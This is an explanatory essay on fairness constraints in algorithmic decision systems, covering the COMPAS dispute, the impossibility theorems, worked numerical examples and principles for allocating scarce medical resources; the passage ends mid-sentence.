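# Fairness constraints in AI decision systems: what they can and cannot guarantee when demands conflict

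## What is a fairness constraint, and what does it constrain?

A fairness constraint is a condition that a system's scores or decisions must meet while the system pursues its main goal. An employment office may want to find work for as many people as it can, and a court may want to detain the defendants who would otherwise commit violent crimes. A constraint limits how they may treat groups or individuals in pursuing these goals, for example by requiring the system to select the same share of men as of women. Researchers have defined at least twenty such conditions for yes-or-no decisions alone.

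*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces research on fairness in prediction to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study whether educational tests were fair predictors of later performance. The subject became a public controversy in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants with a high-risk label, roughly the same share of each race was arrested again. Both findings were correct, but they concern different fairness conditions. Much of the research since then has tried to define such conditions exactly and work out which of them can hold at the same time.

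### From the target label to the final decision

Someone first has to turn the goal into a target label, the recorded quantity that the system will learn to predict. The label can differ a good deal from the goal. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a college that has broad educational aims but settles for predicting grades. Courts care about crime, but their records contain arrests. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily make more arrests there, so the label "no arrest" means only that nobody caught the person. A condition on error rates cannot fix this, because every error rate is measured against the label. The only constraint available at this stage is a rule about which labels designers may use.

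A program then looks for patterns in past cases that link people's recorded features to the label. These cases are often a skewed sample. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. Designers can add a fairness constraint at this stage by altering the training data or by penalising unequal results during training.

Training yields a score that estimates how likely a person is to have the outcome of interest. Some fairness constraints apply to the scores, and others apply to the decisions based on them. The system usually makes these decisions with a cut-off, selecting people who score above it and rejecting those below. When capacity is fixed (a set number of places, organs or investigations), that capacity determines the cut-off. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, model such cases as two steps, prediction and then allocation.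 They prove that when a programme fills every place, the allocation with the most successes also has the lowest weighted total of errors, whatever weights the two kinds of error are given. This is because each extra success means one fewer place given to someone who would not benefit and one fewer person who would have benefited but missed out.

At the allocation step, designers can set different cut-offs for different groups or reserve places, but any requirement they impose then can apply only to predictions. Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, studies how this limit affects a rule that equalises average benefit between two groups. Suppose two people, one from each group, share a single unit of money, and the system predicts that a full unit would be worth 2 to each. Equal predicted benefit means half a unit each. If a full unit is really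 worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other, they gain 1 and 0.5, and nobody could have seen the gap when the money was allocated. In tests on US census income data, the rule held perfectly on the predictions, but about 34% of the original disparity in true outcomes remained in California and 36% in Texas. In Osei's simulations, the average gap stayed about the same as the sample grew from 500 people to 8,000.

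The last stage is human review, which can undo a constraint's effect or achieve the same effect without it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters and a recommendation algorithm across 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, to see whether suitably qualified men and women were selected at similar rates. Recruiters searching by hand did better on this measure than the algorithm alone. Recruiters who went through the algorithm's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves did best. The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, so some of that advantage may come from differences between the vacancies. Reviewers may also have to apply a different standard from the designers'. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a person overseeing a hiring system under the EU's AI Act need not adopt the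 provider's statistical measure of fairness and should look to EU non-discrimination law.

Because so many people shape the decision, a guarantee about the scores covers only one part of it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) concludes that fairness is a property of the whole system, and the Danish recruiters illustrate why.

### Constraints, objectives and bans

An objective ranks the available options, and a constraint strikes some of them out. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, put pretrial detention in this form. Let $\delta(X)$ be the probability that a rule detains a defendant with recorded features $X$, let $Y$ be 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime when released and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. The objective is to maximise

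$$u = \mathbb{E}[Y\,\delta(X)] - c\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(X)],$$

which is the benefit of the crimes prevented minus the cost of the detentions. With no constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least $c$: one cut-off for all. If the court must also detain equal shares of each race, the best rule generally has a separate cut-off for each, perhaps a risk of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. The constrained rule prevents less crime for the same outlay, or costs more. Economists call the best total benefit without the constraint, divided by the best total benefit with it, the price of fairness.

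A constraint on its own gives very little guidance. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that a system can satisfy their criterion trivially by giving everyone the same answer. For example, a programme that rejects every applicant treats all groups equally. Philosophers call this levelling down: achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The system's objective, rather than the constraint, rules this out.

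A ban on using a trait such as race restricts the system's inputs, whereas the constraints above restrict its outputs. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this ban "anti-classification"; others call it "fairness through unawareness". Hardt and colleagues stress that the ban is weak because other features often reveal the trait. COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet ProPublica still found a racial disparity.

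Leaving a protected trait out of a model can create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that can observe a car's colour but not whether its driver is aggressive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, for reasons unrelated to driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it overcharges the group. If its model also includes ethnicity, it can distinguish the group's preference for red from the preference linked to aggressive driving, and in a simple linear model the overcharge disappears.

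A ban on using group membership can conflict with a fairness constraint, because applying a separate cut-off to each group, or checking whether a group condition holds, requires knowing who belongs to which group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists incomplete demographic records as an obstacle to applying group criteria directly. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a ban can also harm the people it is meant to protect.

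### Six hundred places

The same invented case illustrates all the criteria. A programme has 600 places and 4,000 applicants, 2,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Each applicant has a score, which is their estimated chance of benefiting from the programme. In A, 500 people have a score of 50% and 1,500 have a score of 10%. In B, 100 people have a score of 50% and 1,900 have a score of 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the scores are exactly right in each group, so that half of the people with a score of 50% would benefit, and a tenth of those with a score of 10%.

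The obvious procedure is to fill the places from the top. Exactly 600 people have the higher score, so they take every place.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would benefit | 400 | 240 |
| Selected | 500 | 100 |
| Selected and benefit | 250 | 50 |
| Selected and do not benefit | 250 | 50 |
| Would benefit, not selected | 150 | 190 |

The programme produces 300 successes, and no other way of filling the places would produce more with these scores. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome of interest, is 20% in A and 12% in B.

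### Criteria that compare groups

Let $G$ be a person's group and $S$ their score, with $D=1$ if the system selects them and $Y=1$ if they would benefit. Each criterion requires some proportion either to have the correct value in every group $g$ or to be equal across groups.

| Criterion | In words | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Of people with a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and so on for every score | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s$ | holds | holds |
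| Predictive parity | Among those selected, the same share has the outcome | $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=g)$ equal | 50% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates are equal: the system selects the same share of the people with the outcome | $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=g)$ equal | 62.5% | 20.8% |
| Equalized odds | As equal opportunity, and false positive rates are equal too: the system selects the same share of the people without the outcome | also $P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$ equal | 15.6% | 2.8% |
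| Demographic parity | The system selects the same share of every group | $P(D=1 \mid G=g)$ equal | 25% | 5% |

Calibration lets an official read a score the same way whoever it belongs to. Without it, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups. Chouldechova (2017) shows in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity, even though the two conditions sound alike. This can happen because people above the cut-off need not have the same mix of scores in each group. Both conditions hold in the example only because everyone above the cut-off has a score of exactly 50%. If the 500 high scorers in A had accurate scores of 70%, the programme would select the same people,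 but 70% of those selected in A would benefit, compared with 50% in B.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, which both start from what is true of a person rather than what the system predicted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is closer to the viewpoint of the people being assessed, while predictive parity is closer to that of the official, who knows the prediction and has to act on it. Someone who would benefit has about a one in five chance of a place in B and a better than three in five chance in A. The meaning of a false positive depends on what selection brings. In a detention system, it is a harmless person in jail. Here it is a place that did its holder no good, and A's applicants get such places at more than five times the rate of B's.

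Demographic parity takes no account of who would benefit. This is a strength when the target label is untrustworthy, because the condition does not depend on the label, but it is also the basis of the main complaint against parity. Hardt and colleagues object that a system can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If the programme knew exactly who would benefit, parity would still give each group 300 of the 600 places, though only 240 people in B would benefit.

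No way of filling the places satisfies every row of the table at once, and the proof does not depend on the particular numbers.

### Criteria that compare individuals

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed it partly because group shares are so easy to game. A firm that wants nothing to do with a group can match its quota by picking the wrong members of it. Their condition needs a distance $d(x,x')$ between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are entirely different. For a yes-or-no decision it can take the form

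$$|P(D=1 \mid x) - P(D=1 \mid x')| \le d(x,x').$$

"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes that two people's chances of selection may differ by no more than the distance between them, a measure of how different they are. The paper envisages a regulator or civil rights organisation publicly proposing this measure, with the firm then free to pursue any objective within the limit.

The condition depends on how the distance between people is defined, and they admit that justifying a definition is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Anyone who could measure similarity for a task that well would already have most of a good decision rule. In the 600-place example, let the distance be the difference between two people's scores. Filling places by score then treats people with equal scores equally, since everybody with a score of 50% gets in. But it fails the condition, because an applicant with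 50% and an applicant with 10% are only 0.4 apart, while their chances of a place are 1 and 0. Any hard cut-off has this problem with people on either side of it, and the usual remedy is some kind of lottery.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, compares a person with the same person in an imagined world. A decision is fair to someone in A if it would have been the same had that person belonged to B:

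$$P(D_{G \leftarrow A}=1 \mid X=x, G=A) = P(D_{G \leftarrow B}=1 \mid X=x, G=A),$$

and likewise for people in B. The arrow means that the analyst sets the group by hand and lets the consequences follow. In practice this takes three steps. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background factors from the record, changes the group in a causal model, and recomputes the features and the decision. Changing the entry for race on a form while leaving the rest alone would not do, because a different race might have meant a different school and a different address. One safe way to satisfy the condition is to use only features that group membership does not influence.

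All of this needs a causal model, which the authors call a strong assumption. We cannot tell from the tables above whether the programme is counterfactually fair. It probably is not if B's applicants have low scores because of how schools treat members of B.

Some researchers dispute how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent. Counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity if the background factors are independent of group. But they may well not be independent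 among people who have chosen to apply for something, for instance if members of B apply only when they are unusually determined.

### Errors and shares

Most of these criteria measure how often the system is wrong about people, and whether it is wrong more often about some groups than others. A separate and much older body of thought concerns who should get a scarce good when the facts are known. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that research on fair algorithms has conflated the two. Their example is an employment agency with too few support programmes. It might aim to serve all jobseekers equally, reward those who have contributed most, help everyone who falls below some minimum, or start with those in the greatest hardship. Economists add tests such as envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another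 person's share to their own. Even with perfectly accurate predictions, the agency would still have to choose which of these standards to adopt.

The two families can have opposite implications. Suppose that discrimination leaves women out of work for longer than men. Demographic parity, applied to the prediction of who will stay unemployed, gives men and women the same chance of support. But an agency that allocates by need has to see the difference in the prediction to send more support to women. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that the model should describe the world accurately, injustices included, and that most moral concerns should be addressed in the rule for dividing the good.

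That is persuasive up to a point, but a fixed capacity makes the distinction less clear. In the 600-place example, 640 people would benefit, so at least 40 of them must go without however good the predictions are, and the true positive rate still counts them as misses. The gap between 62.5% and 20.8% also arises because the scores identify 250 of the 400 people in A who would benefit, but only 50 of the 240 in B. The rest of B's potential beneficiaries are among 1,900 people with a score of 10%, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. This is neither an error in the scores nor a choice about who deserves what. Bachmat and Livni Navon call it an information gap, and when capacity is tight, it can lead to almost all the places going to the group whose potential beneficiaries are easier to identify.

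People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which of these facts, if any, is unfair. A manager of the programme could say that none of them is, because every place went to someone with the best available chance of benefiting, and two people with the same score got the same answer whatever their group. An applicant from B who would have benefited could reply that she had a third of the chance of getting a place that a similar applicant from A had, and that she is not to blame for how little the scores reveal about people in her group. Someone else might set the predictions aside and object that A has five places for every one of B's.

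## Why can no useful score satisfy all the usual criteria?

The manager and the applicant from B disagree in the same way that Northpointe and ProPublica did over COMPAS. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone above 4 as high risk. ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, showed the twofold gap in high-risk labels among people who did not reoffend. They also showed that, among people who did reoffend within two years, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk label. Northpointe's defence was, in effect, that the scores satisfied predictive parity.

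Chouldechova reran the comparison on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from the same records and confirmed both sides' findings. Predictive parity held, at least roughly, at every cut-off from 4 upwards, while error rates differed by race across the whole range. The gaps in error rates were still large at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had argued was more sensible than 4.

Chouldechova illustrates the effect of such a gap with a hypothetical court that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the races equals the gap in false positive rates times the width of the range. If sentences range from one to three years and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve nearly five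 months longer on average than their white counterparts.

### The identity behind the dispute

Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. The system correctly selects $\text{TPR} \times p \times n$ of them, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly selects $\text{FPR} \times (1-p) \times n$, where FPR is the false positive rate. Let PPV (for "positive predictive value") be the share of those selected who have the outcome. The ratio of wrong selections to right ones is then $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Setting the two ways of writing this ratio equal and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

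$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

In the 600-place example, A has a base rate of 20%, a PPV of 50% and a true positive rate of 62.5%, so its false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.625, or 15.6%. For B, the same calculation gives 0.136 × 1 × 0.208, or 2.8%. Both rates match the counts in the earlier table.

Predictive parity makes the middle term the same for both groups. If the programme also equalises true positive rates, only the first term can differ, and A's false positive rate must be 1.8 times B's. Suppose the programme takes only about 167 of A's 500 high scorers. Someone who would benefit then has a 20.8% chance of a place in either group, but the false positive rates are 5.2% in A and 2.8% in B, and 333 places go unfilled. Apart from selecting nobody, the programme can equalise all three measures only by making no false positives,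 which makes the middle term, and therefore both false positive rates, zero.

The reoffending rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first term is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPVs, Black defendants would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high even if COMPAS flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group. It flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap. Northpointe could not have removed the gap by changing the cut-off without giving up predictive parity.

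### From decisions to scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns decisions, but the same problem arises for scores before anyone chooses a cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues ask for calibration within groups and two conditions they call balance. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

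The proof is short. Let $y$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $x$ the average score of people without it. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups, which makes the left-hand fraction the same. If the base rates differ, the right-hand fraction differs, so the two fractions cannot be equal in both groups. The only exception is the perfect score, with $x=0$ and $y=1$, where the left-hand fraction is undefined and the first equation holds for any $p$. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions but does not help in choosing between people.

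The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of judges as much as to a program. It would apply even if the exact chance of the outcome were known for every combination of recorded features.

Demographic parity, which requires the system to select the same share of each group, creates further conflicts. The share selected is $p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$, where $p$ is the group's base rate. If TPR and FPR are each equal across groups but the base rates differ, the shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, so the system selects people who would benefit no more often than people who would not. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general version for scores. When base rates differ, a score carries no information about the outcome if its distribution is the same in both groups, both overall and among people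 with the same outcome. Nor can a score have the same distribution in both groups and be calibrated within each, because its average would have to equal two different base rates.

Single decisions can satisfy slightly more of the criteria than a score can. The programme could give 100 places to high scorers in each group. It would then select 5% of each group, and half of those selected in each would benefit. This would satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but the programme would turn away 400 people in A who are just as likely to benefit as those it selects.

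### How large the violations must be

These theorems say that something has to give, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the amount. They assume only that the score is globally calibrated: among everyone with a score of 30%, both groups pooled, 30% have the outcome. Let $\Delta_{\text{cal}}(s)$ be the share of people in A with score $s$ who have the outcome, minus the same share in B. Let $\Delta_{\text{bal}}(y)$ be the average score in A minus the average score in B, among people whose true outcome is $y$. Then

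$$\sum_s w_s\,\Delta_{\text{cal}}(s) + w_1\,\Delta_{\text{bal}}(1) + w_0\,\Delta_{\text{bal}}(0) = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(A \mid Y=1) - P(A \mid Y=0)\big].$$

MSE is the score's mean squared error, the average squared difference between score and outcome. The bracket is A's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who do not. Each weight $w$ is the fraction of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by A's share of those people and by B's share. A gap therefore gets the most weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

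In the 600-place example, the mean squared error is 0.114. Group A makes up 62.5% of the people who would benefit and 47.6% of those who would not, a difference of 0.149. The total is 0.114 × 0.149 = 0.0170. Because the scores are calibrated within each group, miscalibration contributes nothing, and the whole total comes from the two balance conditions.

| | Would benefit | Would not benefit |
|---|---|---|
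| Average score in A | 0.350 | 0.163 |
| Average score in B | 0.183 | 0.111 |
| Gap | 0.167 | 0.051 |
| Weight | 0.0375 | 0.2095 |
| Gap × weight | 0.0063 | 0.0107 |

The gap is three times as wide among people who would benefit, but the others account for more of the total because there are five times as many of them.

Designers cannot change the bracket, which depends on the population, but they can reduce the error. For a calibrated score and a yes-or-no outcome, lower error means that people with the outcome have scores closer to 1 on average and people without it have scores closer to 0. When the averages reach 1 and 0, they are the same in both groups. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, contrary to the common view that improving one worsens the other.

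That conclusion needs a qualification, which they partly supply themselves. A better score guarantees a smaller total, but the total is a net figure, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other, and the individual gaps can still grow. Suppose a new test works only for B, and splits its 1,900 low scorers into 300 people with a 50% chance of benefiting and 1,600 with a 2.5% chance. The error falls to 0.100 and the total falls from 0.0170 to 0.0148. But among people who would benefit, B now has the higher average score (0.42 against 0.35), and among people who would not, A's lead grows from 0.051 to 0.084. The weighted gaps are −0.0027 and +0.0175, and their absolute values add up to 0.0202, more than before.

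Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, covering American incomes, German loans and a Portuguese bank's marketing. As they trained four kinds of model on more and more features, the total fell with the error, much as the formula predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that sampling noise does not obscure it. In a second, more informative experiment, they applied methods from two popular fairness toolkits. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another. They also tended to make the scores less accurate, which raised the total. On COMPAS, a penalty on the score gap among reoffenders raised the gap among everyone else until it changed sign. On some of the other datasets, the two gaps shrank together.

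Some of the conflict comes from recording the outcome as yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample in which the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose the outcome is the fraction of next year that someone will spend in work, and a system can determine only whether it will be above or below a half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. If group membership is related to work only through which half a person falls in, the scores are calibrated and balanced, although the groups differ and the predictions are far from perfect. The case is contrived, and the impossibility returns if one group's share rises steadily with the outcome and the predictions never exaggerate differences between people. Still, an agency that records months in work has more room to satisfy both criteria than one that records only whether someone found a job.

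### Would a longer checklist help?

Matsui Smola and Smola's main result is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a system is fair, so a regulator could not guarantee fairness by testing for more criteria. They call this result the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan about catching them all.

In the basic setting, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's features, such as "is selected" or "is over 40 and rejected", between two groups. Suppose a system passes $m$ such comparisons and people are sorted into $m+2$ types. Changing the mix of types in one group without changing its size or any of the $m$ averages means solving $m+1$ linear equations in $m+2$ unknowns, which always have a solution other than no change. So for any checklist there are two groups that pass every test but still differ in a way some further test would detect. If the only test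 is that equal shares are selected, three types are enough: selected applicants, rejected applicants from the city and rejected applicants from the countryside. Two groups can have the same share selected while one has far more of its rejected applicants in the countryside. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion rests on too strong an assumption, that any difference between the groups' data is potential unfairness. A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of a place satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, yet if the two groups' records differ in any way, one of the theorem's criteria is still "violated". That criterion compares the applicants themselves and need not involve the decision at all. Matsui Smola and Smola accept in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the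 application.

They also show that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria. If a regulator cares only about quantities that are weighted sums of ten features, comparing the groups' averages on those ten features is enough to check all of them. In the 600-place example, the scores take only two values, so comparing the share of each group with a score of 50% shows whether the groups have the same distribution of scores. Even with richer data, a few well-chosen tests can capture much of the difference between groups. On the COMPAS records, after accounting for the two criteria that capture the most variation between people, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure.

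The theorem is a good answer to a company that claims its system must be fair in every respect because it has passed twelve tests. But it doesn't undermine the claim that a system has passed the tests that matter, if the person making that claim can defend the choice of tests on moral grounds.

### Tolerating small gaps

Real programmes don't need the rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. But "close" can cover a wide range, which Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) set out to measure in *The Possibility of Fairness*.

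They let true positive rates, false positive rates and PPVs each differ between groups by up to a set tolerance, and counted the arithmetically possible combinations of rates on a fine grid. Summed over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained possible when the groups' base rates were up to 10 points apart, and sometimes up to 20. The most combinations were possible when base rates were near 50%.

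Fair selections were usually possible in five real datasets, which included Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. In 29 of 32 pairings of an outcome with a trait such as sex or race, at least one selection size allowed all three conditions to hold within the tolerance, with no loss of PPV. One of the three exceptions was a German-language exam, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome. A task about travel times in New York had a slightly larger gap between racial groups, but all the rates were closer to 50%, and any selection size from 5% to 55% of people could work.

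These results are weaker than they sound, because the search program used everyone's true outcome to choose whom to select. They show that a fair selection existed, but not that anyone could have found it in advance. In the 600-place example, the programme could use hindsight to choose 360 people from A and 240 from B, half of whom would benefit in each case. True positive rates would be 45% and 50%, false positive rates would be 11.3% and 6.8%, and there would still be 300 successes. All three gaps are within 5 points. But the programme has only the scores to select with. If it fills every place and keeps all three gaps within 5 points, it can produce at most about 176 successes. Bell and colleagues say the next problem is to find models that can make such selections.

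A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. If a court detains 2% of innocent people in one group and 7% in another, it meets a 5-point tolerance, even though innocent people in the second group are three and a half times as likely to be jailed.

### Calibrated scores, equal errors in decisions

The impossibility theorems apply all the conditions to the same output. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates, and prove that both can hold when base rates differ between groups. The official applies one cut-off to everyone, and the designer adjusts the scores so that this cut-off produces equal error rates. For a given cut-off, this is possible if there is a decision rule with equal error rates under which, in each group, the share of selected people who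 have the outcome is at least the cut-off and the share of rejected people who have it is below the cut-off.

The 600-place example passes the check with a cut-off of 30%. The designer could replace the original scores with these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 50% (186 people) | 35% (158 people) |
| Lower score | 17% (1,814 people) | 10% (1,842 people) |
| True positive rate | 23.3% | 23.3% |
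| False positive rate | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Every score is calibrated within its group, and an official who accepts anyone above 30% makes errors at the same rate in both groups. The designer has achieved this by discarding information. In A, the designer randomly picks 186 of the 500 high scorers to keep their 50% score. The other 314 are pooled with everyone else and given the pool's average of 17%, though the designer knows that these 314 people have a 50% chance. In B, 58 randomly chosen low scorers join the 100 high scorers. A more careful design would discard information about fewer people, but it would still have to put those 314 below the cut-off.

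Predictive parity no longer holds either, because half of those selected in A would benefit, compared with only 35% in B. The official now selects 344 people, of whom 149 would benefit. With the original scores, the official selected 600, of whom 300 would benefit. Elzayn and Goldin's total also rises, from 0.0170 to 0.0187, because the new scores are less accurate.

The loss is so large here because the original scores contain little information about B. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data always widen the range of solutions, whereas with very high or very low cut-offs the only solution is to reject or accept everybody. On COMPAS, their method removed the error gaps and kept the scores calibrated. In a lending example, the lender's profit and creditworthy applicants' chances of a loan were both higher with their method than with a model that left out sensitive features.

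### Changing the base rates

The remaining exception in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is equal base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that a decision rule can sometimes bring these about, because people respond to how a system will treat them. Their model suits cases such as tax compliance. Each person decides whether to comply, at a personal cost $c$, and then an imperfect system decides whether to treat them favourably. If favourable treatment is worth $r$, complying pays when

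$$c \le r \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

The base rate is now the share of a group whose costs fall below that line, so the institution can change it by adjusting $r$, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. In their scheme, the system first adds some randomness to its decisions so that both groups have the same error rates. The institution then sets the stakes for each group so that equal shares comply. As a result, equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. Penn and Patty prove that, for any two groups in their model, there is such a scheme that does not discourage compliance in either group.

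The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different people. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive, and complying is more burdensome throughout the second group. If decisions have the same consequences in both groups, that gap can never close. The simplest solution is to reward favourable decisions in the second group only, which brings both groups to 50%. The first group could have a reward too, as long as the second group's was larger. Income-based fines work in a similar way, but few people would accept fines that depend on race.

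Equal stakes can be enough when neither group has higher costs throughout. In a second example, a strong common incentive raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only common stakes that equalise the groups are negative, so the institution has to penalise compliance. Compliance then falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. This is an especially perverse form of levelling down, since the institution satisfies two fairness criteria by making most people break the rules.

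To set the stakes, an institution would need to know how costs are distributed in each group, although it cannot observe any one person's cost. The approach also works only where people can still change the outcome the system predicts. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses, so a hospital could not use the approach to equalise how many patients in each group have a disease.

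## Which moral claim should a constraint protect?

When base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy every fairness criterion, so someone has to decide which ones to give up. That decision depends on what an institution owes people when there is not enough for everyone. Doctors and philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone used a model to allocate resources.

### One dose, two patients

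Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with the same infection. Vera is 58. Her chance of survival is 10% without the drug and 50% with it, and if she survives she will probably live another 20 years. Tom is 28. His chance of survival is 50% without the drug and 80% with it, and if he survives he will probably live another 50 years. Vera turned down a free vaccine, which nobody offered to Tom.

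| Principle | Relevant fact | Who gets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Need or urgency | Without the drug, Vera has a 10% chance and Tom 50% | Vera |
| Expected benefit, in lives | The drug adds 40 points to Vera's chance and 30 to Tom's | Vera |
| Expected benefit, in years | The drug adds 8 years for Vera and 15 for Tom, on average | Tom |
| Priority to the worst off, over a whole life | Tom has had 28 years and Vera 58 | Tom |
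| Responsibility | Vera refused the vaccine | Tom |
| Equal chance | Both need the drug to have their best chance of living | Whoever wins a coin toss |

Even the fourth row is open to dispute, since Vera is the worse off of the two if only present health counts.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), sorted rules like these into four families: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and rewarding social usefulness. They concluded that no single principle was enough and proposed a "complete lives system" that combines several. It favours younger people with a good prognosis, so it would probably give the dose to Tom. It excludes "sickest first", the principle that most clearly favours Vera, partly because that principle ignores how much good the treatment would do.

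A designer already takes a side here by choosing a target label. A model that estimates how much the drug improves survival favours Vera, and one that estimates added years of life favours Tom. Comparing error rates between groups would not reveal this difference.

### Claims and chances

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to decide between them. No one would suffer more than one death, so he saw no reason to add the losses together. Most philosophers disagree. A common objection is that if one life on each side makes a tie, adding a second life to one side should break it, because otherwise that person's death counts for nothing. Taurek's view would also undermine the objective of most allocation systems, which is to maximise a total.

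John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) allows total benefit to matter but separates it from fairness. Some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning duties owed to that person. The hospital might also have reason to treat Tom because more years of life would result, without owing him those years. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, a lottery can give each claimant a chance instead of a share. If Vera's claim were twice as strong as Tom's, a weighted lottery would give her a two-thirds chance. Broome accepts that the extra good from choosing someone without a lottery can outweigh the unfairness.

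The group criteria correspond to different views about who has equal claims. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, point out that demographic parity treats groups as equally deserving on average, whatever their members' true outcomes. Equalized odds treats people as equally deserving only if they have the same true outcome. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a more general principle: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race, sex or other morally arbitrary traits. If $J$ stands for the justifying features, the simplest version for a yes-or-no decision is

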